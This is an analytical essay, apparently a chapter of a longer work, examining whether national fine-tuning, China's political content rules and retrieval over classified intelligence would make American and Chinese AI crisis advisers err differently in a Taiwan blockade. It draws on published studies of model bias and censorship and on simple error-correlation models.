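Fine-tuning seems able to change which country a model sides with. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small models before and after post-training, in which the developer fine-tunes a model and trains it on people's ratings. They described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and had each model choose which country had acted more justifiably. To rule out a habit of picking one position or word, they swapped the countries' names and roles and also asked which had acted *less* justifiably. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios gave answers consistent enough to use.

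Six of the seven models were close to neutral before post-training, including Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, although its pre-training text was mostly Chinese. After post-training, Qwen favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. The three Western models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. This six-to-one split is not conclusive, since chance would produce one at least as lopsided one time in eight, but a test that also counts the size of the moves gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032). Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China.

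This is the best evidence for the sceptic's first premise, because it shows that a developer's choices after pre-training can create a national difference that was barely there before. It does not show that the difference reduces correlation in a crisis. The question of who acted justifiably has no correct answer to score against. Qwen's tilt also depended on the opponent, and was very strong against the United States and Japan but weak against Indonesia and Venezuela. Across questions about many countries, the tilt would vary, as the premise requires. In a standoff with the United States, the opponent stays the same, so much of that variation disappears.

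Itzhak and colleagues trace biases to pre-training, while Bladon and Bent trace them to later training. Both could be right, because they measured different things. A model may get its habits of reasoning mostly from pre-training and its bias toward particular countries mostly from later training. That bias would matter when officials ask the model who is to blame for a collision at sea, while its habits of reasoning matter more when they ask how many ships they would lose.

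### What the militaries can train on

Tuning a model for one nation's use requires material from that nation, and the most valuable material is secret. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, judges that the PLA and China's defence industry are probably prioritising specialised models over general ones. The most ambitious plan comes from a research institute of NORINCO, a state-owned arms maker, which applied for a patent in October 2024 and received it in May 2025.

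The institute's inventors start from ChatGLM, a family of open models from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They propose to gather public reports, accounts from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite and map data, and technical details of weapons. They would organize these into nine datasets, including one on tactics and strategy, and use them to create fine-tuning examples that military specialists check and periodically update. A separate store would supply current intelligence when the model answers a question. The model would help with every step of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to recommending operations.

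An adviser built this way would be close to what the sceptic has in mind, because American models would not have been trained on most of its data. But a patent only shows that somebody designed a system, and Haver warns that developers have reason to exaggerate. He finds only three likely cases of Chinese military bodies buying or seeking generative AI for intelligence work, including one system to watch for disease outbreaks. In 2023 researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science complained that there was too little text for training models on defence technology, and that state secrets were difficult to use. One likely reason is that a model may reveal them to a user without the right clearance. But Cheung reports that other Chinese researchers have built training sets from classified documents and used feedback from military personnel.

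The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reported in March 2026, citing MIT Technology Review, that the department was discussing secure data centres where companies could train military versions of their models. At the time, models could read classified documents but could not be trained on them. The department planned to begin with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. According to Fortune (2026), the military version of ChatGPT does not use the department's data for training, so it won't gradually learn American military thinking from officers' conversations with it.

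A military that can't train models on its secrets will train them largely on public text, where the two sides' training data overlaps. Much of the Chinese work that Haver describes concerns open-source intelligence, which draws on news, websites and social media. In one patent application, Academy of Military Science researchers propose tuning a model to write Chinese briefings from English-language websites. The company TRS says it has supplied an open-source intelligence model to military customers, including the PLA's National Defence University. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also describes PLA requests for systems that use open-source data to support strategic decisions. American models have probably learned from many of the same articles.

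Other projects would change a model's skills more than its beliefs. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract key information, draft documents and analyse flight paths, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Tuning a model to analyse flight paths need not change its predictions about what an American president will do.

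Some Chinese military models started from foreign ones. The Academy of Military Science built ChatBIT, a model for military questions and open-source intelligence, on Meta's Llama 13B. The contractor DataExa says the platform behind its military model combines ChatGLM with Llama and BLOOM, a model from the international BigScience project. An application from the Academy's War Research Institute discusses fine-tuning through OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. These projects date from 2023 and 2024. By spring 2025, DeepSeek appeared in PLA and defence-industry procurement records far more often than ChatGLM or Qwen, so direct use of American models has probably declined. Where it continues, the national fine-tuning has to overcome any errors inherited from the American model.

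ChatBIT offers one small example of tuning that led two models with the same ancestor to give different answers. Its developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that other researchers had made from the same Llama model. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the lab's work accurately and Vicuna described it incorrectly. The developers chose the example, and it concerns a fact anyone can look up, but it shows the kind of mistake that extra training fixes well.

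Training on a nation's own past analysis can also add errors. Haver warns that a model trained on ideologically slanted intelligence reports will very likely write slanted ones, and could reinforce a reported tendency in China's intelligence services to assume the worst of foreigners. China's rules on political content may have a similar effect. Such a slant would lower the correlation only if it distorted some judgements much more than others.

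### Do Chinese and American models already judge differently?

Publicly available models show how much a developer's nationality matters before any military tuning. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models rate two mundane international policies from 0 to 100: a shared customs platform for small exporters and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. He changed only the last sentence, which named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter, and ran each combination ten times.

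When the models gave only a number, the three American ones scored the policies lower if China or Russia supported them. DeepSeek scored the policies about the same whoever supported them. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment, asking for a short justification with each score. The table shows how many points lower each model rated the policies with Chinese support than with American support.

| Model | Number only | Number with a justification |
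|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.4 | 13.3 |

When DeepSeek had to explain its answers, it penalised Chinese support slightly more than GPT-5 did, and Russian support much more, by 27 points against GPT-5's 16.5. Its explanations also resembled those of the American models, citing concerns about data sharing and trust. An official preparing for a crisis would normally want reasons, so the answers given with explanations are the better guide to how an AI adviser would behave. On that evidence, DeepSeek's apparent independence was shallow, and a government that saw only the bare numbers would have overestimated it.

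The experiment can't measure error correlation, because it used only two policies and neither has a correct score. A supporter's identity can also be a fair reason to doubt a policy, particularly one that involves sharing data about cyberattacks. The experiment does show that a tilt can vary by subject. Without a justification, Claude's penalty for China was 8 points on customs and 27 on cyberattacks, while GPT-5's was much the same on both. But both models are American, so this is a difference between companies and not clearly between nations.

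Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* and found little sign of national difference. They gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about matters such as care, loyalty and authority, and which 517 Chinese and 515 American people had already answered. The second was a set of 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism are justifiable, with answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people. Each model answered each survey 20 times in every condition, and the researchers averaged the replies.

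They first rescaled the answers so that every person and every model had the same average. This removed differences in overall level, such as a habit of giving high ratings, and kept the pattern of which items scored higher than others. They then measured how closely each model's pattern matched each person's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey, their match with Chinese respondents was on average 0.30 lower than their match with Americans. This gap was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones, a difference of 0.03. These figures cover only fifteen models, because the other five refused to answer some questions, such as those on abortion. On the moral questionnaire, a model's origin made no detectable difference to the gap.

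Haslett and colleagues also tried to make the models answer more like the people of a given country. Asking the World Values questions in a respondent's own language improved the match by 0.042, and telling the model it was a citizen of the respondent's country improved it by 0.038. On the moral questionnaire, the improvements were 0.017 and 0.014. These improvements left most of the American lean in place.

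The causes are uncertain, because the companies don't disclose their training data. Haslett and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: English makes up about half the text on the web, some Chinese developers may have trained on American models' output, and companies in both countries train their models to be harmless. The last explanation fits the results of the moral questionnaire, where Chinese respondents differed from the models and the Americans mainly in how much weight they gave to care for others.

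### From values to strategy

If Chinese companies, under official orders to instil socialist values, still produce models with American ones, then national tuning may change little, and advisers in both capitals may reason alike about war. This argument is partly right. Haslett and colleagues removed level shifts, so their result concerns the pattern across questions, which is what the argument's premise is about. The suspected causes are also general. If English text dominates what models learn about divorce, it may well dominate what they learn about naval warfare.

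The rest of the inference is weak. Questions of value have no correct answer, so two models that both approve of divorce have not made a shared mistake. Models can also share a lean towards American values and still differ in other ways. Their average match with an individual respondent was only about 0.4 on one survey and 0.2 on the other, so they could differ considerably from one another. The companies tuned these models for the general public. A general staff has no reason to reward harmlessness, and if harmlessness training produces some of the American pattern, military tuning might remove it.

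Qwen 2.5 was among the models that answered the values surveys like an American, yet Bladon and Bent found that it sided with China 18 to 1. The versions differed in size, so the two results don't come from quite the same model. But they suggest that a model's answers about casual sex and corporal punishment are a poor guide to how it will judge a confrontation between states.

Simulated crises come closer to strategic judgement. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played a game about the sovereignty of Greenland. The three Chinese models, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, had a modestly different pattern of escalation from the five Western ones, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. All eight escalated more when primed with coercion. That looks like a large shared tendency and a smaller national one, although an escalatory move is not necessarily an error.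 Such comparisons also need many runs, because noise is easily mistaken for a national difference. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions.

### How would a fight go?

When leaders ask how a fight over the blockade would go, national fine-tuning should help most with the parts of the question that each military keeps good records on. The US Navy knows how many of its ships are fit to sail and how often its missiles fail in trials, and the PLA knows the same about its own forces.

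Suppose public sources overrate both America's missile stocks and China's ability to keep ships at sea, and both governments' AI advisers repeat both errors. If each adviser is then tuned on its own military's records, Washington's corrects the missile error and Beijing's corrects the ship error. Each still makes one error, but they no longer share any. This is the most convincing version of the sceptic's premise, because the advice becomes both more independent and more accurate. It requires militaries to train models on these records, which are among their most closely guarded secrets. Supplying the records with each question might work as well with less risk.

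The hardest parts of the question have no such records. Nobody has fought a modern naval war over Taiwan, so no archive can show how long it would last or what losses would make either side stop. War games fill some of the gap, but their results depend on what the designers assumed. An adviser trained on a hundred games in which the losing side gives up after three weeks will learn to expect that outcome. Tuning each country's adviser on its own games will make their errors differ if the American and Chinese designers made different assumptions, but it will entrench a shared error if both took their assumptions from the same published studies.

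Even a visible disagreement between the tuned advisers might not help much. Suppose a war would last 30 weeks, and both foundation models estimate six. After tuning, Washington's adviser predicts four weeks and Beijing's predicts nine. The estimates differ by more than a factor of two, so officials comparing them would think the advisers were independent. Yet both governments would still go to war with too little ammunition because they expected a short one.

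Training on officers' ratings has a similar limit. The officers don't know how the war would go, so they will tend to reward answers that match their own expectations. The better the training works, the more the adviser's errors resemble those of the staff it serves. The American and Chinese advisers will diverge if their officers hold different mistaken beliefs. If the officers hold the same ones, the advisers' errors will stay correlated, but the advisers could still add almost no correlation, because each would mostly be repeating what its government already believed.

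## China's rules on what models may say

Before a Chinese company can offer a chatbot to the public, it must show regulators that the chatbot keeps to approved political content. American companies face no such test. The sceptic's second premise is that this pressure gives Chinese AI advisers errors that American ones lack, above all about Taiwan. That is true only if the pressure also affects the models that the army and the ministries use, and changes those models' estimates as well as their wording.

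### From a political principle to a test score

The legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven agencies issued together. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, incites separatism or undermines national unity. Beijing regards any claim that Taiwan is a separate country as separatism. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion must also go through a security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators. More than 700 products had completed filing by December 2025, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025).

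GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since November 2025, quantifies these principles. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published its full text as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, individual rights and unreliable answers. DeepSeek, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

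Before pre-training, a developer must check a sample from each data source, such as a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it falls under any of 29 of the risk types, the developer can't use that source. The developer checks again after collecting the data and then filters whatever is left. When people inspect at least 4,000 items of the filtered text, 96 per cent must pass, and the required rate rises to 98 per cent when software inspects a larger sample.

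During training, the developer must treat safety as one of the main measures of the quality of the model's output. The standard suggests fine-tuning on examples that annotators have labelled for these risks. The developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it updates every month, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. One contains questions that the model must refuse, and the other contains questions that it must not refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs. The limit for wrongly refusing harmless questions is 5 per cent, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a think tank in Bratislava. A company therefore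 has to teach its model acceptable answers, because it can't comply by making the model decline every awkward question. An analyst will find a slanted answer harder to notice than a refusal.

Other controls are outside the model. The company maintains a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and screens what users type. It can suspend people who keep entering banned material. These controls don't apply when an organisation downloads the model and runs it on its own computers.

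A clause on accuracy in the standard could matter more for forecasts than the political list. It directs companies to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This is harmless on most subjects, but if the mainstream perception in China of what Taiwan's people want is wrong, a company that follows the clause will train that error into its model.

It is unclear how strictly companies follow these rules. CSET, which published the English translation, doubts that regulators can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

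### Do the rules reach the army?

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, research institutes and professional bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The article doesn't mention the armed forces, but the Measures appear not to cover a model on a closed military network, because it is not a public service.

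The Cyberspace Administration of China and National Development and Reform Commission's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) advise civilian government departments to use only filed, market-tested models for general tasks such as drafting documents. A department may train its own model for specialised work. If it provides AI services itself, it must comply with the Interim Measures. The guidelines list decision support among the uses of AI, but their examples are disasters, emergencies and domestic policy, not foreign crises. A Chinese diplomat who uses AI to draft a briefing on Taiwan is therefore probably using a model that has been through the political tests.

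The army may get the same tuning even though it has no legal duty to have it. The 90 per cent pass rate applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so a company can't reach that figure by adding a filter. A system prompt might raise the pass rate somewhat, but the standard recommends fine-tuning, and an army that downloads the fine-tuned weights gets the tuning with them.

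Tests of downloaded models support this. According to CEIAS's summary, *R1dacted* tested DeepSeek-R1 on local computers and found that the model itself was censored, not only DeepSeek's online service. Ko (2026) reports in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* that the same research found the censorship carried over to models distilled from R1.

An army with access to the weights could also try to train the censorship out. The American search company Perplexity has offered a version of DeepSeek with fewer restrictions. Bladon and Bent's finding that Qwen acquired its tilt towards China after pre-training suggests that further training could reduce it. But such training would not restore information that the developer had removed from the pre-training text.

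Whether anyone in the PLA would order such a change depends on politics. Haver expects developers in the army and the defence industry to favour ideologically compliant models, because the army is more likely to adopt them. Researchers at a Chinese police university have warned that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work and weaken the Party's leadership of it. But some people in the army evidently want objective answers. Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science list "value bias" among the technology's reliability problems and hope that AI will help analysts notice their own biases.

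Officers' complaints will probably do more to remove the refusals that conformity causes than the slant, so ordinary military adaptation may get rid of only the refusals. Users will notice at once if a model refuses to discuss Taiwan's government, and they will ask for a better one. But an answer that overestimates support for unification by 20 points will look like any other.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

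Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) has the most careful measurement of refusals. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, mostly from 2023. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. They repeated the questions in 100 separate conversations with nearly every model.

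When Pan and Xu asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models that Pan and Xu scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites.

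Pan and Xu then considered explanations other than regulation. If censorship of Chinese-language text were the only cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious, they should also do badly on uncontroversial questions, but the gap between the two groups shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions.

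These comparisons suggest that regulation is the cause, but Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and can't establish this. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was based on a version from before the Interim Measures took effect, but it was also developed at a university, which could equally explain its openness. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that official audits concentrate on politically sensitive questions. That gives companies a strong reason to be cautious with such questions, even though the eight socialist-values risks only have to make up a fifth of the test bank.

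A false biography can be checked against known facts, so this study does find mistakes that Chinese models make and American models mostly don't. But those mistakes are about dissidents and protests, which matter to few decisions in a naval crisis.

CEIAS tested whether the same habits affect answers about the rest of the world. In April 2026 its researcher asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities, first in English and then in Mandarin. The topics ranged from cuisine and geography to elections, surveillance and the war in Ukraine. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how much material about China had displaced material about the country in question. A score of 2 or 3 counted as a failure.

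In one failure, the researcher asked how Australia views the international order, and Kimi began with Australia but soon moved on to China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party. Failures depended more on the topic than on the country. On political opposition, Kimi failed 69 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 19 per cent, whether or not the country was friendly to China. On alliances, history, and most economic and technological subjects, all four models gave clear answers.

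Mandarin made the problem much worse for three of the four models. The table gives the failure rates on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Since Chinese officers will mostly ask in Mandarin, the right-hand column is more relevant. But the figures are rough, because an AI scored the answers and the researcher asked each question only once per language. The questions also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, and some of these may add their own instructions or run altered versions of a model. Above all, the scores measure intrusive material about China, not factual accuracy. An answer could therefore fail because of its slogans despite a correct estimate, or pass with a wrong estimate in neutral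 language.

A third study removed the politically sensitive names from the questions. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned 1,200 news stories into general questions, such as how corporate downsizing affects society. They put these to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, then used GPT-4o to judge which answers contained Chinese state propaganda. In simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, GPT-4o flagged 6.8 per cent of DeepSeek's answers and 4.8 per cent of the OpenAI model's. In English it flagged one answer from DeepSeek and two from the OpenAI model.

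So when a question doesn't name a person or place, the Chinese model differs much less from the American one. An American company has no duty to uphold socialist values, so the 4.8 per cent probably reflects official phrases that its model picked up from Chinese-language text, which decades of censorship have shaped. To that extent, China's controls lead models on both sides to make the same errors.

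One difference persisted on geopolitical questions in simplified Chinese, where GPT-4o detected anti-American sentiment in 16 per cent of DeepSeek's answers and in none of the OpenAI model's. One DeepSeek answer portrayed the United States as an over-extended hegemon. An AI adviser in Beijing that relied on that portrayal might well predict that Washington would back down.

### Taiwan as a special case

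Taiwan triggers the conformity training more reliably than any other subject. When CEIAS asked the four models its 40 questions about Taiwan, 81 per cent of the answers failed. Qwen, which did comparatively well on other sensitive topics, failed 97.5 per cent of the time, and even GLM-5 failed half the time. When asked in English about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

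In February 2026, Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, tested 17 models on ten questions, each asked in traditional Chinese and in English. The questions included whether Taiwan is a country and who its president is. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge that the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name) governs itself, and avoid phrases such as "province of China".

GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both Chinese and English, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none. Other results matched the developer's nationality less closely. China's MiniMax M2 scored 5 in Chinese and 6 in English, the same as the American Grok 3. The French model Mistral Large 3 scored lower than both, with 4 in Chinese and 3 in English.

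Ko also found that several Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese, and speculates that their developers tune them to influence foreigners. The evidence for this is thin. Kimi's scores on the ten questions differed by one answer (2 in Chinese, 1 in English), and only DeepSeek Chat's gap (5 in Chinese, 1 in English) was statistically significant. CEIAS, by contrast, found that Kimi and DeepSeek did far worse in Mandarin.

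These tests measure a model's political position, not the accuracy of its forecasts. A model could fail all ten of Ko's questions and still estimate correctly how many people in Taiwan would accept rule from Beijing. The CEIAS result has a similar limit. In a crisis over Taiwan, nearly every question an officer asks will contain the sensitive word. But if the model's answer begins by stating that Taiwan belongs to China and then gives the usual estimate of the island's fuel stocks, the error in that estimate does not change.

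### When conformity changes an estimate

Suppose an officer in Beijing asks a model what share of Taiwan's people would accept unification to end a blockade, and that without conformity training the model's answer would be 15 per cent. With the training, it might refuse to answer, give the same figure in official language with a sentence about compatriots on both sides of the strait, or change the figure to 60 per cent.

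When the model refuses, the officer turns to a human analyst, and the two governments' errors on the question correlate about as much as they would have without AI. Refusals therefore reduce the correlation that AI adds, but only because Beijing gets no AI advice on the subject. Official language doesn't affect the correlation unless the officer mistakes it for evidence. Only the jump to 60 per cent adds a national component to the adviser's error.

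Research on models' reasoning gives conflicting hints about which of these is more common. CEIAS describes a 2025 paper by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara that compared DeepSeek's internal reasoning with its final answers. The reasoning contained sensitive facts that the final answers omitted or rewrote, so an officer who could read the reasoning might recover them. But Ko quotes reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 that includes the claim that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. A model that starts from the official position may carry it into a forecast.

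Conformity training may also damage work that has nothing to do with politics. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, also cited in CEIAS's summary, found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time. When they added politically sensitive context, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, the likelihood of severe flaws rose by as much as half. Nobody seems to have tested whether mentioning Taiwan has a similar effect on calculations of convoy sizes or fuel consumption. If it does, Chinese AI advisers would make technical mistakes that American ones don't.

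The rules on training data could have a deeper effect. The standard counts material from Taiwan as foreign, so a developer has to balance it with domestic sources. A Taiwanese newspaper that routinely calls Taiwan a country might exceed the 5 per cent limit if the developer's checkers count this as undermining national unity. A model trained without such newspapers would know less about how people on the island talk about war, and changing its instructions later would not supply that knowledge. Chinese developers may filter less strictly in practice. Chinese models answered Haslett and colleagues' values surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people, which is hard to explain if their training text was mostly official.

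Even when conformity does change estimates, the change has to be large to have much effect on the correlation, because it affects one side only. To halve the correlation, it must quadruple the variance of the Chinese adviser's errors. Suppose it shifts the answers by a fixed amount on a fifth of the questions, and that these are not questions on which the adviser was already unusually wrong. The shift must then be 4.3 times the standard deviation of the adviser's earlier errors:

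required shift = √(3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8)) ≈ 4.3 standard deviations

If the standard deviation was 10 percentage points, the shift would have to be 43 points. A shift that large is conceivable for the share of Taiwan's people who would accept unification, where the official line may be very far from the truth, but hardly for the number of ships that will get through a blockade. A slant that is about the same on every question about Taiwan is only a level shift.

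### Different mistakes, and more of them

Suppose the American and Chinese governments' AI advisers are each wrong on 20 per cent of important judgements, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both are then wrong on 12 per cent of judgements, and at least one is wrong on 28 per cent. Now suppose that conformity raises the Chinese adviser's error rate to 50 per cent and lowers the correlation to 0.1. Both are still wrong on 12 per cent, because the Chinese adviser makes so many more errors that more of them coincide with the American adviser's by chance. At least one is now wrong on 58 per cent.

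The correlation has fallen by four-fifths, which is a great success by the sceptic's measure, but joint mistakes are as frequent as before and it is twice as likely that at least one government is misreading the situation. Haver warns that conformity could contribute to this kind of error by strengthening a tendency in China's intelligence services to assume the worst of foreigners. Haver thinks this could lead to miscalculation, overreaction and escalation.

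The same warning weakens the premise in another way. Haver cites accounts of China's intelligence services in which pressure to conform already makes their analysis less objective. If Beijing's human analysts already lean towards the official line on Taiwan, a model that leans the same way only preserves an existing difference from Washington's analysis. A Chinese model without conformity training might bring Beijing's judgements, including its errors, closer to Washington's. On this view, the rules stop AI from increasing the correlation between the two governments' judgements on political questions, but don't reduce it below its old level.

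### American rules on ideological neutrality

The United States now also has a political requirement for the AI its government buys. President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete, and ideologically neutral. The order's main example of a dogma to avoid is "diversity, equity and inclusion".

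As in the Chinese system, a government is using its power over companies to influence what models say. A supplier that wants federal contracts may well fine-tune its model to suit the administration. If both governments pushed their AI advisers towards their own political positions, the advisers' errors would diverge faster than if only one did.

But the order is unlikely to do this for advice about a blockade. It applies only to government purchases and has no counterpart to China's bank of 2,000 questions. It calls for guidance that lets companies comply by disclosing such things as their system prompts, and that makes exceptions for national security systems, which would provide most crisis advice. It focuses on race and sex in American life and prescribes no position on Taiwan. Its requirement that models be truthful, if companies could meet it, would reduce errors rather than create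 errors specific to one country. American models do have political tilts on foreign affairs, as Chupilkin found with policies that China supports, but those tilts appeared without any law requiring them.

### What do Taiwan's people want, and what would they resist?

Conformity should affect this question more than any other in the blockade, and it may affect the two halves differently.

National Chengchi University in Taipei has polled people in Taiwan on unification and independence since 1994. Most choose some form of the status quo, and only a very small share want unification as soon as possible. An American model can repeat these results. A Chinese model may have learned them too, but its training discourages it from presenting Taiwan's people as a separate public with a right to decide. It might leave the results out or attribute them to manipulation by separatist politicians. A Chinese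 officer who relied on it would then overestimate how welcome unification would be, while an American officer who relied on the American model probably wouldn't. This is where the sceptic is most likely to be right that the two sides' errors diverge, and they would diverge only because Beijing would be more wrong.

Polls cannot settle what people would resist. If the official line leads a model to treat opposition to unification as coming from a few leaders, it may predict that the public will abandon those leaders once food and power run short. In the earlier example, both advisers expected Taiwan to hold out for about sixteen weeks when it would hold out for forty. Suppose conformity to the official line lowers the Chinese estimate to eight weeks. The two estimates now differ by a factor of two and look independent, but both are still too low, and the Chinese error has grown from about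 24 weeks to 32. Beijing has more reason to begin a blockade that it expects to win in two months. Washington, still expecting Taiwan to surrender within four months, may rush to break the blockade by force.

If both models instead overestimated how long a population holds out under blockade, perhaps because their training text celebrates famous sieges, a slant towards predicting early surrender would bring the Chinese model's estimate closer to the truth. The two models' errors would become less alike, and the Chinese model's error would shrink without any improvement in its reasoning.

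Researchers could measure how much of this happens by asking Chinese and American models to predict Taiwanese poll and election results from after the models' training ended, in both languages and many times over. They would need to run the Chinese models from downloaded weights, as an army would, and compare each with a version retrained to remove the political conformity. If the original made larger errors about Taiwan's public opinion than the retrained version, and its errors were less correlated with the American models', the rules would be changing estimates. If the two versions predicted the same numbers in different wording, the rules would be changing little besides the phrasing. Pan and Xu, CEIAS, Ko, and Huang and colleagues did not ask for forecasts, so their results are compatible with either outcome.

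## Retrieval from each side's classified intelligence

The third premise is the sceptic's strongest because secret intelligence could make the two governments' advice differ by removing errors from both sides, whereas China's conformity rules do so mainly by adding errors to one. If Washington's AI model can retrieve intercepted Chinese orders and Beijing's can retrieve satellite reports on American bases, each may drop a mistaken assumption that both learned from public text. This doesn't require training either model on secrets.

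### From a question to an answer

Suppose an officer in Washington asks whether China is about to attack the warships escorting a convoy to Taiwan. A typical retrieval system goes through five steps:

1. Query. The model turns the officer's question into one or more searches. A model that expects attacks to begin with missiles will search for missile units and may never look for minelayers.
2. Search. Software compares the query with the passages in a database, usually by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and picking the closest matches. It can find only what the government has collected and what the officer has clearance to see.
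3. Ranking. The software or a language model sorts the matches by relevance and passes on the few that fit into the model's input. If a language model does the sorting, its assumptions affect which documents it favours.
4. Reading. The model works out what the passages mean. An intercepted order cancelling leave for missile crews could point to a strike, an exercise or a precaution against an American strike.
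5. Answer. The model combines the passages with what it learned in pre-training and writes an estimate.

Two rival advisers can share assumptions about what to look for, what is relevant and how to interpret it, even if their databases have no documents in common.

Models differ somewhat in the documents they favour. *When LLMs Disagree* (2025) had Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen judge whether documents were relevant to the United Nations' development goals. The models disagreed on 15 to 20 per cent of the decisions for each goal. Among the disputed documents on energy, Llama judged 19 relevant and Qwen only one. Llama favoured documents on systems and infrastructure, while Qwen favoured those on electrochemical components. But the models agreed on the rest of the decisions, so for most documents the ranking step would not filter out a shared assumption.

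A government can also take some of these choices away from the model. The NORINCO institute's patent uses templates that specify the role, instruction, context, input data and output format for each intelligence task. According to Haver, a database that the operators update in real time helps fill in the templates. The system would then look for what its designers thought important, which might differ from what American designers would choose. An article in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, said such a database is needed because a large model works like an encyclopedia and cannot replace up-to-date intelligence.

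### The effect of weighting

How far retrieval lowers the error correlation depends on how much the documents count against the model's prior, meaning the answer it would have given without them. Treat the adviser's estimate as a weighted average of the prior and of what the evidence alone would suggest. If w is the weight on the prior, then

error = w × prior error + (1 − w) × evidence error

Let every prior error and every evidence error have a variance of 1, and let the prior errors be unrelated to the evidence errors. By the same reasoning as in the earlier variance model, the correlation between the two advisers' errors is

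error correlation = (w² × prior correlation + (1 − w)² × evidence correlation) ÷ (w² + (1 − w)²)

The table assumes that the two advisers' prior errors correlate at 0.8.

| Weight on the prior (w) | Correlation if evidence errors are independent | Correlation if evidence errors correlate at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

The 0.8 is close to the 0.77 average in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, whose three models answered without searching for documents, but is probably too high for an American model paired with a Chinese one. Starting from 0.5, which is closer to what Li, Li and Cong found for Claude and Qwen, would reduce every figure in the middle column by three-eighths.

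With independent evidence, the correlation falls quickly because the formula squares the weights. One well-informed side is enough to make it low. If Washington's adviser puts a weight of 0.2 on its prior and Beijing's puts 0.8, the correlation is only 0.19. Conformity rules on only one side would have to distort the advice enormously to lower the correlation as much.

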